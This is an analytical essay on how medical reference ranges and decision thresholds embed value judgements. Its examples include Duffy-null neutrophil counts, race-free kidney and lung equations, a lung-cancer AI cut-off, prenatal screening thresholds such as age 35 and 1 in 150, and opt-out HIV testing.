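*Establishing Reference Intervals for White Blood Cell and Absolute Neutrophil Counts* (Barouqa, Ashfaq and colleagues, 2026) reports a range built for this group from six years of hospital records in Mobile, Alabama. The records included 1,695 adults with both a blood count and red-cell typing, of whom 610 were Duffy-null. Excluding people with cancer, autoimmune disease, pregnancy and other complicating conditions left 122 healthy people, just over the minimum. The middle 95% had neutrophil counts from 1,010 to 4,340, while the hospital's existing range was 1,800 to 7,300. Three quarters had counts of 1,760 or less, so most of the group would have been abnormal by the hospital's range.

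But the Mobile patients may not be typical of Duffy-null people. Their median count was 1,450, while *The Duffy-null genotype and risk of infection* gives a mean of 2,820 for Duffy-null Black participants in UK Biobank, a large research database. The hospital had some reason to type the Mobile patients' blood, so they could differ from volunteers in ways the records don't show.

Hibbs, Chipare and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Assessment of Absolute Neutrophil Counts and White Blood Cell Counts*, built ranges for healthy Duffy-null adults in Namibia, Saudi Arabia, the UK and the US. The lower limits for neutrophil counts ran from 820 in Namibia to 1,210 in the US, and the four groups did not differ significantly. Yet the local ranges mislabelled 21.7% of the American group and 50.9% of the Saudi group as neutropenic. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the local cut-offs.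 The Saudi hospital's lower limit was 2,500, according to *The Duffy-null phenotype in Saudi Arabia* (2026), while the usual British limit is 2,000.

The wrong label sends healthy people to blood specialists needlessly, according to *Incidence of Typical Neutrophil Count With Fy(a-b-) Status Among Hematology Referrals* (2025). *Systematic Duffy phenotyping reveals high prevalence of Duffy-null genotype among neutropenic patients* (2026) cites a study in which 63% of African American patients who had a bone marrow biopsy for an isolated low neutrophil count were Duffy-null. According to the same paper, the usual thresholds exclude 20–30% of Duffy-null people from cancer trials, and psychiatrists stop clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, because of harmless low counts.

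A separate range for Black patients would be a poor remedy. Hysong, Shuey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of the phenotypic consequences of the Duffy-null genotype*, found that race does not accurately predict who is Duffy-null. More than a third of African Americans do not have this blood type, and a neutrophil count of 1,200 deserves attention in that group. Hibbs and colleagues found no significant difference in counts between Duffy-null Black and non-Black people. Because the blood type explains the low count, it is a much better basis for a reference range than race.

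Recruiting more diverse volunteers would not have solved the problem either. The American Society of Hematology's *Duffy-null Associated Neutrophil Count (DANC)* puts the Duffy-null share of the US population at 10%. Merz, Story and colleagues (2023), in *Absolute neutrophil count by Duffy status*, found neutrophil counts below 2,000 in 19 of 80 healthy Duffy-null adults and in none of the other participants. On those figures, about 2.4% of a representative American sample would fall below 2,000. A laboratory following the guideline exactly could therefore set its lower limit at about 2,000, and almost all its "low" results in healthy people would come from those who are Duffy-null.

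The society has since published Duffy-null ranges for adults and children, using data from 23 US sites. The lower limit is near 1,000 for adults and between 500 and 900 for children, depending on age, according to its podcast HemeTalks. Healthy Duffy-null people have the most to gain if their blood type has been tested, but the change could harm a few of them. If a drug lowers a man's count from his usual 2,800 to 1,100, he is still inside the new range, and a doctor who looks only at the range may miss the drop.

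### Taking race out of the kidney equation

Doctors use an equation to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood (the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, use this equation to show how many value judgements a simple formula can contain. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting it for age, sex and race, with race entered as Black or non-Black. The widely used 2009 version raised every Black patient's estimate by about 16%. A Black patient who would otherwise have scored 18 scored about 21, which is above the cutoff of 20 at which patients in the United States start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant.

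The developers had added race to make the estimate match directly measured filtration more closely. In 2020 major hospitals began to object that the adjustment could delay kidney transplants and that it treated race as a biological trait. A national task force then recommended a new equation, refitted without race.

Black patients with failing kidneys gained the most. In January 2023, the US transplant network required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed. By March 2024, more than 14,300 of them had received credit for additional waiting time, about two years on average. The supply of kidneys did not grow, so other candidates moved down the list.

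Some Black patients were also worse off under the new equation, because doctors use eGFR to choose drug doses and to decide who may donate a kidney, and a lower estimate can mean a smaller dose or a refusal. Inker and colleagues, who published the equation in 2021, reported that it underestimated filtration by about 3.6 units in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in everyone else. The old equation had overestimated it by about 3.7 units in Black participants and only 0.5 in the others. Estimates for non-Black patients therefore became less accurate, which can make their kidneys look healthier than they are. Yu and colleagues argue that treating accuracy as the only goal is a value judgement, and so is considering only some of the outcomes.

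### Race-neutral lung function

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. Software compares the result with a prediction based on age, sex and height. Older equations also used race and predicted smaller lungs for Black people, so a Black man and a White man of the same age and height could blow out the same amount and only the White man would count as impaired.

No single gene explains the average difference in lung function between racial groups as the Duffy variant explains low neutrophil counts. Poverty, polluted air and poor nutrition in childhood can all stunt lung growth. A race-specific range may therefore treat the effects of deprivation as normal for the people who suffered it. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a race-neutral equation that averages across groups.

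Diao and colleagues estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 that the switch would change whether 12.5 million Americans count as having impaired breathing. They also estimated that diagnoses of impairment without airway obstruction would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Yearly disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans.

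A Black patient may gain a diagnosis and compensation, but the same result could disqualify him from a job that requires strong lungs or lead a surgeon to decide against removing a tumour. The effects are reversed for white patients. The old and new equations predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well, so the choice between them depends largely on which of these gains and losses matter more.

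### Charts that describe growth and charts that prescribe it

In pregnancy, staff compare a fetus's size on an ultrasound scan with a growth chart. A descriptive chart shows how large fetuses actually are in some population. If many of the women in that population smoked or ate badly, their small babies lower the chart's values, and a fetus that is small for the same reason may look average. Growth charts for children with Down's syndrome are also descriptive.

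A prescriptive chart is meant to show how fetuses should grow, so its makers include only women whose circumstances favour growth. The INTERGROWTH-21st project, which published its charts in 2014, screened 13,108 pregnant women in eight countries for good health, good nutrition and a low risk of complications, and accepted about a third. After further exclusions, the researchers used measurements from 4,321 pregnancies to build the charts, which they offered as one standard for every country.

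A year later, the fetal growth study of the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development reached a different conclusion. It had also recruited healthy women at low risk, but found that average fetal size differed between racial and ethnic groups. It estimated that a chart based on White women would put up to 15% of other women's fetuses below the 5th percentile. So even a prescriptive chart needs a comparison group. Using one standard for everyone may lead doctors to send women with small but healthy fetuses for extra scans or an early delivery, while using separate charts may lead them to miss fetuses that are small because something is wrong.

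### Learning a range from hospital records

Hospitals already hold millions of test results, and software can derive ranges from them without recruiting anyone. In the Hoffmann method, the software removes outliers, plots the running total of results from lowest to highest, and fits a line to the straight part of the plot, which is assumed to represent healthy people. It then calculates the limits from that line. A laboratory gets thousands of results from its own machines and patients, enough to set ranges for subgroups. Alpay and colleagues mention a British study of more than half a million patients that put the range for blood calcium at 2.19 to 2.56 mmol/L, compared with the previous consensus of 2.20 to 2.60.

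Hospital databases are hard to build reference ranges from because most people in them were tested for a suspected problem. Laboratories try to correct for this by leaving out inpatients, or people whose other results were abnormal. Both filters are criteria for health, and the second relies on existing ranges. Software also cannot detect a problem that most people share. *Iron deficiency diagnoses expected to soar under new standards* (Viviani, 2026) reports that up to a third of US adults could count as iron deficient under the American Society of Hematology's revised recommendations. A range drawn around the middle 95% of adults would classify only 5% of them as abnormal.

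In *Extracting Physician Group Intelligence from Electronic Health Records*, Weber and Kohane (2013) looked at how soon doctors repeated a test, without considering whether the patients were healthy. They assumed that doctors wait longer after a reassuring result. Their data covered 97 tests at two Boston hospitals, with 100,000 repeats of each. For white blood cells, doctors waited longest, almost two weeks, after a count of about 6,000. Above 16,000, nearly all of them repeated the test quickly. For hCG, a hormone of pregnancy, there were two reassuring levels, one for pregnant patients and one for everyone else.

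The pattern generally matched the hospitals' printed ranges. This is perhaps less impressive than it looks, since doctors may have repeated some tests early because the printed range marked the results as abnormal. The software would then have partly reproduced the laboratory's earlier choice of range. Weber and Kohane do not propose replacing the standard method. If a hospital did replace it, a Duffy-null patient would be no better off, because the software would learn to flag the same low counts that worried the doctors.

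### Comparing patients with themselves

A personal baseline seems to avoid the problem, because the comparison is with the patient's own earlier results. Laboratories can calculate a "reference change value", the smallest difference between two results that is unlikely to be chance:

√2 × Z × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the machine's imprecision and CV_I is a healthy person's day-to-day variation, both as percentages of the average. Z depends on the confidence level the laboratory chooses. If CV_A is 3% and CV_I is 5%, the reference change value at the usual 95% confidence (Z = 1.96) is about 16%. A rise from 80 to 90 could easily be chance, while a rise from 80 to 95 probably is not.

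Comparing a person's results with their own earlier ones helps most when people differ a lot from one another but each stays fairly steady, because someone can then change considerably without leaving the group's range. If a man's neutrophils fell from 2,800 to 1,100, this comparison would reveal the drop at once, whatever his blood type.

The calculation still depends on other people. The estimate of day-to-day variation comes from studies of people whom researchers judged to be in a steady state, and someone has to choose Z. A patient having a first test has no baseline, and if a patient was already ill at the first test, the baseline reflects the illness. A slow decline may never produce a large enough change between two results to be flagged. Prenatal screening has no earlier healthy result from the same fetus, so it has to compare the fetus with a group.

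Personalising a range by age or fitness instead of past results also has limits. Alpay and colleagues give the example of an athlete, whose level of the muscle enzyme creatine kinase may be high because of exercise. Comparing the athlete with other athletes makes sense, but two patients who are equally unusual for their own groups can still have different chances of being ill, because disease may not shift results by the same amount in both groups.

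### The laboratory's answer

Laboratory specialists would say that much of this criticism targets a claim they don't make. They gave up the term "normal range" decades ago because "normal" has too many meanings. Liu and colleagues, who discourage the word because it divides people into the normal and the abnormal, describe a reference range as a way to identify results that are atypical of a chosen population and may therefore deserve another look. Timbrell adds that disease develops gradually, while a range only classifies a result as inside or outside. He wants clinicians to learn the limits of ranges and read each result alongside the patient's symptoms and history. When studies have linked a particular level to later illness, he thinks a decision limit based on that evidence is sometimes a better guide.

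The reference range is defensible as a statistical tool. A doctor who knows that one healthy person in twenty falls outside it can use it sensibly, and anyone can check whether a result is "atypical of this group". But this defence depends on the choice of group, because a patient learns very little from a result that is atypical of a badly chosen one.

The software that delivers the results typically prints an "H", an "L" or an asterisk beside any number outside the range. The mark doesn't show who was in the comparison group, and a result just past the limit can get the same letter as one far beyond it. Timbrell describes laboratory systems that can also attach a comment automatically, or order another test when a result crosses a limit, before any doctor has seen it. He also worries that busy clinicians look only at the highlighted numbers. In practice, the software often draws the line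 between normal and abnormal that the specialists reject.

Programmers could do better without much trouble. Barouqa and colleagues suggest printing the Duffy-null range next to the usual one, with a standard explanatory comment. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports in *Researcher discusses how a genetic variant drives racial health disparities* that some institutions already add the Duffy-null range as a footnote. But if the software still calculates the flag from the usual range, a healthy Duffy-null patient gets an "L" beside her count, and her doctor has to read the footnote to learn that the flag may mean nothing.

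## How a decision threshold weighs one error against another

Unlike a reference range, a decision threshold has to account for what happens to the people on either side of it. Wherever the threshold is set, some people will receive unnecessary care and others will miss care they need. In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out where a doctor should set the threshold if they know how bad each of these errors is.

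### Pauker and Kassirer's rule

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability *p*, and no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the patient has the disease, meaning how much better off she is with treatment than without it. Let *H* be the harm of acting needlessly, meaning how much worse off treatment leaves a patient who doesn't have the disease. Treatment then has an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. The doctor should treat when the benefit is at least as large as the harm:

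*p* × *B* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *H*

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

*p* ≥ *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Among ten patients who each have a 10% chance of the disease, one gains nine units from treatment and nine lose one unit each, so the doctor has no reason to prefer treating or not treating. A safer or more effective treatment lowers the threshold. The harm, *H*, must count everything lost by treating, including money and staff time that could have gone to other patients.

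The formula also works backwards. Anyone who acts above a threshold *t* behaves as if the ratio of *B* to *H* were (1 − *t*)/*t*.

| Threshold | Implied ratio of benefit to harm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 1.7% | 58 to 1 |
| 1 in 150 | 149 to 1 |
| 1 in 270 | 269 to 1 |

Every threshold implies a ratio like this, even if nobody considered it. A maternity service that uses a cut-off of 1 in 150 acts as if offering further testing did 149 times as much good in an affected pregnancy as it did harm in an unaffected one. That may be reasonable, since a needless offer does much less harm than a needless operation. But a manager who changes the cut-off to 1 in 270 nearly doubles the ratio, even if they only meant to match a nearby hospital.

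In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first, which produces two thresholds. With the same nine-to-one ratio and a harmless test that has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate, these are about 1.2% and 50%. If the patient's chance of disease is below the lower threshold, testing is pointless because even a positive result would leave her below the 10% treatment threshold. Above 50%, testing is pointless because even a negative result would leave her above 10%, and the doctor would treat her anyway. Between the two thresholds, the doctor should test and follow the result. If the test itself can do harm, as amniocentesis can, the range in which it is worth doing narrows at both ends.

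The formula needs care when doctors define a disease by the event they are trying to prevent. A patient who has had a blood clot, for example, may have another, and drugs that prevent clots can cause bleeding. Djulbegovic and colleagues recommend comparing the risk of another clot with the harm of the drug divided by the share of clots it prevents. If a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, treatment is worthwhile when the risk of another clot is above 2.5%, or above 5% for a patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a clot. Many guidelines call a five-year risk above 30% high and a risk of 3% or less low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone calculated these figures.

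### Thresholds that nobody derived

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, searched the literature that followed Pauker and Kassirer's work and found that people who set thresholds have generally not based them on the pair's rule. Djulbegovic and colleagues agree that doctors rarely use the rule, and suggest this is because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those used in practice. The gap could mean the rule leaves out something doctors care about, or that practice is wrong, but in either case most thresholds come from convention.

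Machine learning classifiers usually report a positive result when the estimated probability reaches 0.5. This minimises the total number of errors, which makes sense only if false positives and false negatives are equally bad. In the earlier example of 100,000 pregnancies, of which 200 are affected, the screening test made 3,014 errors (2,994 false positives and 20 false negatives). Software that never flagged anyone would make only 200 errors and so be 99.8% accurate, but it would be useless for screening.

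The Youden index, which the American statistician William Youden proposed in 1950, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Developers who use it choose the cut-off that maximizes it. The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. In the same 100,000 pregnancies, one point of sensitivity is two affected pregnancies and one point of specificity is 998 unaffected ones, so the index treats one missed case as equal to 499 false alarms. If 1,000 of the pregnancies were affected instead of 200, the figure would be 99, even though neither error would be any better or worse for the woman who suffers it. When a score is an accurate probability, the Youden cut-off equals the prevalence, so the rule flags every woman whose result raises her chance even slightly above the average.

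Other developers fix one error rate in advance. Holding the false-positive rate at 5%, for example, lets a laboratory predict its workload. But if the average age of pregnant women rises, the laboratory has to raise its cut-off to stay at 5%, and a woman can lose the offer of a test because other women are older. Fixing sensitivity at 95% instead means accepting that the test will miss 5% of cases, and the number of false alarms then depends on how good the test is. Neither approach compares the harm of a false alarm with the harm of a missed case.

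Developers often plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off, producing the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Dominitz and Manski call this curve irrelevant to treatment because it shows how often affected people test positive, whereas a doctor needs the chance that a person with a given result is affected. That seems too harsh, because someone who also knows the prevalence and the ratio of harm to benefit can find the best point on the curve. But neither the curve nor the area under it, the figure developers usually advertise, provides those two numbers.

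Medical panels often recognise that the two errors differ but don't explain their thresholds. The US National Comprehensive Cancer Network recommends preventive treatment for healthy women whose chance of breast cancer in the next five years is above 1.7%, and yearly checks for the rest. Dominitz and Manski found no rationale for this figure in the documentation. They also find it curious that the figure doesn't vary with a woman's age or other illnesses, which could change how much she loses from either error. The American tamoxifen trial of the 1990s admitted younger women if their risk was at least that of an average woman of 60. The 1.7% threshold resembles this entry rule, but a rule for choosing trial participants is a weak reason for treating patients.

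### A lung cancer threshold fixed at 0.10

*Tri-Reader* (Tushar and Lo, 2026) describes a system that marks possible lung nodules on CT scans, and its choice of threshold is easy to examine. Two detection programs search each scan. When they disagree about a spot, two further models each score its likelihood of being cancer from 0 to 1, and the system averages the scores. If the average is at least 0.10, the spot stays on the list for human experts. Tushar and Lo chose this threshold by trying several on validation data with 417 cancers and about 1,145 spots that were not cancer.

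| Cut-off | Cancers missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 1,117 |
| 0.04 | 5 | 1,048 |
| 0.08 | 10 | 866 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 725 |

At a threshold of 0.10, the system kept 397 of the 417 cancers, missed 20, and produced 725 false positives. Tushar and Lo explain that this setting kept sensitivity high while reducing the experts' work by a manageable amount, and that it is near the point where the scores for cancers and non-cancers start to separate. They do not say how bad they think a missed cancer is.

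Their choice still implies a limit on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false positive. Raising the threshold from 0.08 to 0.10 missed ten more cancers and avoided 141 false positives, or about 14 for each cancer. Anyone who prefers 0.10 on these grounds is treating a missed cancer as no worse than about 14 false positives. Raising the threshold from 0.04 to 0.08 avoided about 36 false positives for each additional cancer missed.

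A ratio of fourteen to one would be alarming in a clinic, where a missed cancer may go untreated. But Tri-Reader is a research tool that helps experts label scans for training other software, and a spot that falls below 0.10 can still stay on the list if its detection score is high enough. A missed cancer leaves a gap in a dataset, and a false positive takes a little of an expert's time, so the ratio may well be right for that job. A hospital that reused the software without changing the cut-off would apply the same ratio to patients, even though nobody chose it for them.

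### Should scientists choose the threshold?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid such judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake *inductive risk*.

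Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He pointed out that people use the same finding for different purposes. A doctor about to give a child a polio vaccine should want more assurance that it contains no live virus than a vet about to give it to a monkey, so a single laboratory verdict can't suit both. Pauker and Kassirer's rule fits this division well, because the scientist can supply *p* while the doctor and patient supply *H* and *B*.

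Dominitz and Manski give Jeffrey some mathematical support. They measure a method by its *regret*, which is how much worse off patients are than they would be if the doctor knew the true probabilities. If the prediction model is correct and the sample is very large, a researcher can estimate the probabilities without knowing what patients value, and a doctor can then choose the threshold with no regret, whatever those values are. This generally fails when the model is wrong, as most are to some extent, and choosing the model and the threshold together can then do better. In some of their simulations, though, a wrong model with a well-chosen threshold did almost as well as a correct one.

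Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's, and said that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%. Jeffrey did not think that having a degree of confidence means accepting anything, and he seems right on this narrow point. In 2000, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas raised a more practical objection. She described how pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides, from a study of the pollutant dioxin, counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline slides as cancer makes regulators more likely to overestimate the danger, while not counting them makes an underestimate more likely. Pathologists make these decisions before anyone calculates a probability, so reporting only the probability doesn't remove them.

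Medical AI has the same difficulty, because people have to label borderline images before a model can learn from them. The training method can also build in a view about how much each kind of error matters. Only 352 of the 4,745 nodules used to train one of Tri-Reader's two cancer models were cancers, so Tushar and Lo gave mistakes on cancers more weight, in proportion to their rarity. This is common practice, but it inflates the scores. If such a model learned its task perfectly, a score of 0.10 would correspond to a true chance of cancer of about 0.9% among nodules like those in its training data. A doctor who read the score as 10% would be relying on somebody else's weighting of the errors. Dominitz and Manski can find no good justification for this kind of adjustment. They prefer the computer scientist Charles Elkan's advice to train on the data as they are and account for the consequences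 of errors afterwards.

Jeffrey's reply can therefore work when a device reports an accurate probability to someone who is free to act on it, but not when the device shows only a label. The eye-screening system IDx-DR outputs an instruction to refer the patient or to rescreen in 12 months, so its manufacturer has already weighed one error against the other. A doctor who weighs them differently cannot work out the probability from the word "negative". The manufacturer could meet the objection by showing the probability or by publishing the ratio of harms behind its threshold, though a probability would be little use in a clinic where nobody is trained to interpret it.

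However, showing the number is not always enough. A woman in England who considers a chance of 1 in 151 high is still not offered further testing, because the service uses its own cut-off to decide who gets the offer.

### Why 35?

For decades, doctors in many countries offered amniocentesis to pregnant women aged 35 or over. The usual explanation is that at 35, the risk of a miscarriage from the procedure equals the chance that the baby has a chromosomal condition. *State of the Art and Science* (2008) puts both at about 1 in 200.

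This "equal risk" argument is an application of the threshold rule. Let *r* be the chance that amniocentesis causes a miscarriage, *M* the loss that a woman attaches to a miscarriage, and *D* the loss that she attaches to the birth of a child with Down's syndrome. If the baby is unaffected, the procedure does an expected harm of *r* × *M*. If the baby is affected, it avoids a loss of *D* but carries the same risk of miscarriage, so the net benefit is *D* − *r* × *M*. Putting these into *H*/(*H* + *B*) gives:

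threshold = *r* × *M* / *D*

With a miscarriage risk of 1 in 200, the threshold is 1 in 200 only if the woman considers the two outcomes equally bad. It is 1 in 100 if she considers a miscarriage twice as bad as the birth, and 1 in 400 if she considers the birth twice as bad. An "equal risk" threshold therefore depends on a value judgement that the two outcomes are equally bad, not on medical facts alone.

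The model also assumes that a diagnosis leads to termination, since otherwise amniocentesis would not prevent the birth. But some women would continue the pregnancy and want the result only so they can prepare. Many parents and disabled people would also reject the premise that the birth of a child with Down's syndrome is a loss to be compared with a miscarriage.

The figures match only roughly. According to *Contemporary Prenatal Diagnosis*, the miscarriage risk of 1 in 200 came from a US National Institutes of Health study published in 1976. But *The limited effect of information on Israeli pregnant women* puts the chance of Down's syndrome at about 1 in 350 at age 35 and 1 in 100 at 40, so for that condition alone the two risks would not be equal until a woman's late thirties. The match is better when all chromosomal conditions are counted together, but these differ so much in severity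 that a single value for *D* makes little sense.

Money probably mattered more than equal risk. *Historical Aspects of Genetic Counseling* (2002) concludes that the age of 35 came mostly from a cost-benefit analysis, and that the equal-risk story is a collective memory that the historical record does not support. In a 1999 commentary, summarized in *Use of age as a threshold for recommending prenatal diagnosis is questioned* by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, Miriam Kuppermann and colleagues traced the American rule to a 1979 consensus panel and named three reasons for it: a shortage of laboratory capacity, equal risk, and cost. The panel calculated that testing women from 35 upwards would cost less than it would save by preventing births of children with Down's syndrome.

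The economic version uses the same formula in dollars. In an invented example where a test costs $500 and each birth prevented saves $100,000, testing pays for itself above a chance of 1 in 200. Kuppermann and her colleagues objected that medicine doesn't usually have to save money to be worthwhile. The calculation also counts a person with Down's syndrome only as an expense, and leaves out miscarriages and what the woman wants.

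Other countries chose different ages. Israel began offering free amniocentesis to women over 37 in 1980 and lowered the age to 35 in 1993, according to *Genetics and genomic medicine in Israel*. *Attitudes to prenatal screening among Norwegian citizens* reports that Norway offered early scans and blood tests mainly to women over 38. The biology of ageing is much the same in all these countries, so the differences must come from budgets, estimates of the procedure's risk, or values. The chance of Down's syndrome rises substantially but gradually through a woman's early and mid-thirties, and appears to jump at 35 only in statistics that group women into five-year bands.

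### What pregnant women preferred

Kuppermann and her colleagues also tested the assumption that women consider the two outcomes equally bad. According to AHRQ, 83% of the women in the team's data would prefer a miscarriage caused by the procedure to the birth of a child with Down's syndrome. In a fuller study published in 2000, the team interviewed 539 pregnant women from varied backgrounds in the San Francisco Bay area. They measured preferences in two standard ways. In a *time trade-off*, a person says how much of her life she would give up to avoid an outcome. In a *standard gamble*, she says what risk of death she would accept to avoid it. The answers give each outcome a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for better outcomes.

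On average, women rated miscarriage 0.09 higher than a birth affected by Down's syndrome in the time trade-off and 0.11 higher in the standard gamble. But the median difference in the standard gamble was only 0.02. At least half of the women therefore saw little difference or thought miscarriage was worse, and those who strongly preferred miscarriage pulled the average up. Among women who were eligible for prenatal diagnosis but had declined it, the two outcomes scored about the same.

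Grobman, Dooley and colleagues (2002), in *Preference assessment of prenatal diagnosis for Down syndrome*, interviewed 186 pregnant women at a university hospital. The average score for a miscarriage was 0.76. For the birth of a child with Down's syndrome, it ranged from 0.78 if the condition was mild to 0.65 if it was severe. Women who wanted prenatal diagnosis gave 0.79 to a miscarriage and 0.73 to the birth of a child with Down's syndrome of unknown severity.

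On a scale where a healthy birth scores 1, the women who wanted a diagnosis assigned an average loss of 0.21 to a miscarriage and 0.27 to an affected birth. With a miscarriage risk of 1 in 200, the formula gives a threshold of about 1 in 257. That threshold would suit few of them individually, because their scores varied widely, with standard deviations at least as large as the average losses. Women rated mild Down's syndrome about the same as a miscarriage and severe Down's syndrome as clearly worse, so the right threshold for a woman may depend on how her doctor describes the condition.

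Both studies asked women to imagine outcomes. Gajdos, Garrouste and Geoffard (2016), in *The subjective value of a life with Down syndrome*, instead inferred preferences from what 28,341 women in France did after a screening test between 2003 and 2007. On a scale where the loss of the pregnancy is 0 and a healthy child is 1, the women's choices implied an average value of −0.6 for a child with Down's syndrome. A woman with average preferences therefore valued avoiding that birth at 0.6 of a healthy pregnancy, so she would have accepted amniocentesis only if the chance of Down's syndrome was above about 1 in 60.

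During the same period, French health insurance paid for amniocentesis in full if the chance was above 1 in 250 or the woman was 38 or older. Women signed a document that put the risk of miscarriage at 1 in 100. If policymakers used that figure and the same reasoning, the 1 in 250 threshold implies a value of −2.5. Gajdos and colleagues conclude that the state wanted to prevent these births more than the women did. They suggest that women may not have counted the costs to society, or that officials may have overestimated the burden on families.

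Like the women in the American interviews, the French women on average considered an affected birth worse than a miscarriage. Their threshold of 1 in 60 is much higher than the 1 in 257 calculated from the scores that Grobman and colleagues collected, because the two calculations use different assumptions. The French model uses a miscarriage risk of 1 in 100 and treats termination and miscarriage as equally bad, while the earlier calculation used 1 in 200 and assigned no loss to a termination. On those earlier assumptions, the French values would give a threshold of about 1 in 320. The French estimate also assumes that women calculated expected outcomes using the official figures. The exact value of −2.5 also deserves little weight, because it would be −1.25 if officials had believed the miscarriage risk was 1 in 200. None of the three studies supports applying one threshold to women as if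 they all had the same preferences.

### From an age to a number

Once blood tests and ultrasound could estimate each woman's chance of a pregnancy with Down's syndrome, services began to replace the age rule with a risk cut-off, which was often based on the age rule. American laboratories adopted 1 in 270 because that was roughly the chance for a woman of 35 in mid-pregnancy. A younger woman whose blood test put her chance above that figure could then get the same offer as a woman of 35. The Madrid hospital and the Chinese researchers described earlier also used 1 in 270, decades after the American panel settled on 35.

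In 1998, Rosalinde Snijders, Kypros Nicolaides and colleagues published a large British study of an early test based on the mother's age and nuchal translucency. At a risk cut-off of 1 in 300, the test flagged about 82% of pregnancies with Down's syndrome and 8% of unaffected ones. Sending 8% of all pregnant women for an invasive procedure would be expensive and cause many miscarriages, so a service using such a test had good reason to consider a stricter cut-off.

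Ogilvie and Akolekar (2014) report in *Pregnancy Loss Following Amniocentesis or CVS Sampling* that the National Screening Committee considered both the cost of testing and the risk of miscarriage when it set Britain's threshold of 1 in 150. At the time, British clinics commonly told women that amniocentesis carried a 1% risk of miscarriage, based on a 1986 randomised trial. Ogilvie and Akolekar argue that this figure was out of date and too high. Simply comparing miscarriage rates between women who have an invasive test and women who don't also exaggerates the danger, because a thick nuchal translucency and a low level of PAPP-A make women more likely both to have the test and to miscarry without it. Akolekar had led a study of more than 30,000 pregnancies in which chorionic villus sampling added no statistically significant risk once the researchers allowed for such differences.

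The table uses the formula for amniocentesis to show how much weight each cut-off gives to an affected birth relative to a miscarriage. These weights depend heavily on the estimated risk of miscarriage.

| Cut-off | Weight if the miscarriage risk is 1 in 100 | Weight if it is 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 150 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 270 | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| 1 in 300 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

When the risk of miscarriage from an invasive test was put at 1 in 100, Britain's threshold implied that an affected birth was one and a half times as bad as a miscarriage. At the 1 in 200 that the NHS now quotes, the unchanged threshold implies that the miscarriage is worse. If Ogilvie and Akolekar are right that the true risk is lower still, a service would have to offer invasive tests to many more women to give the two outcomes equal weight.

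The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists no longer uses a threshold to decide which pregnant women should be offered chromosomal analysis. It recommends that doctors offer it to all of them, whatever their age or risk, according to *Indication and diagnostic method selection for invasive prenatal genetic testing*. Each woman can then compare the outcomes for herself, though the tests still cost money.

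England has kept its cut-off of 1 in 150, although women with a higher chance can now have a cell-free DNA test, which carries no risk of miscarriage. The risk of miscarriage therefore cannot explain why a woman with a chance of 1 in 200 isn't offered the test too. Extra false alarms might, but there would be few at a false-positive rate of 0.04%. The main reason for keeping the cut-off is probably cost, as it seems to have been for the age cut-off of 35.

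## What makes an option the default

A default is what happens to a person if nobody chooses otherwise. In English prenatal screening, the threshold of 1 in 150 determines which group a woman is in, and the default determines what happens to that group. The health service could change either alone. It could keep the threshold and test women below it unless they refused, or it could move the threshold to 1 in 270 and still test only women who said yes.

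A recommendation is advice about what to do, and it can accompany any default. A doctor may urge a patient to have a test but still wait for her to agree. In 2007 the World Health Organization combined a recommendation for HIV testing with a default of testing. According to *Improving utilization of and retention in PMTCT services*, health workers recommend the test to pregnant women and carry it out unless the woman declines. In a routine offer, staff ask every patient but test only those who accept, while under a mandate patients have no choice.

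### One test under four arrangements

*Cash incentives versus defaults for HIV testing* (Montoy, Dow and Kaplan, 2018) reports a trial that compared three ways of offering the same HIV test. The table adds a mandate, which the trial did not include.

| Arrangement | What staff tell the patient | If the patient says nothing | If the patient objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request (opt-in) | She can let staff know if she wants a test | No test | No test |
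| Active choice | "Would you like a test today?" | Staff ask again, or take silence as a no | No test |
| Done unless declined (opt-out) | "You will be tested unless you decline" | Test | No test |
| Required | She must have the test | Test | Test |

The trial ran from 2011 to 2013 in the emergency department of an American teaching hospital. Staff told every patient that the department was offering rapid HIV tests as a routine service, with results in an hour or two. They then used one of the three wordings, chosen at random for each patient. They also offered some patients $1, $5 or $10 to take the test.

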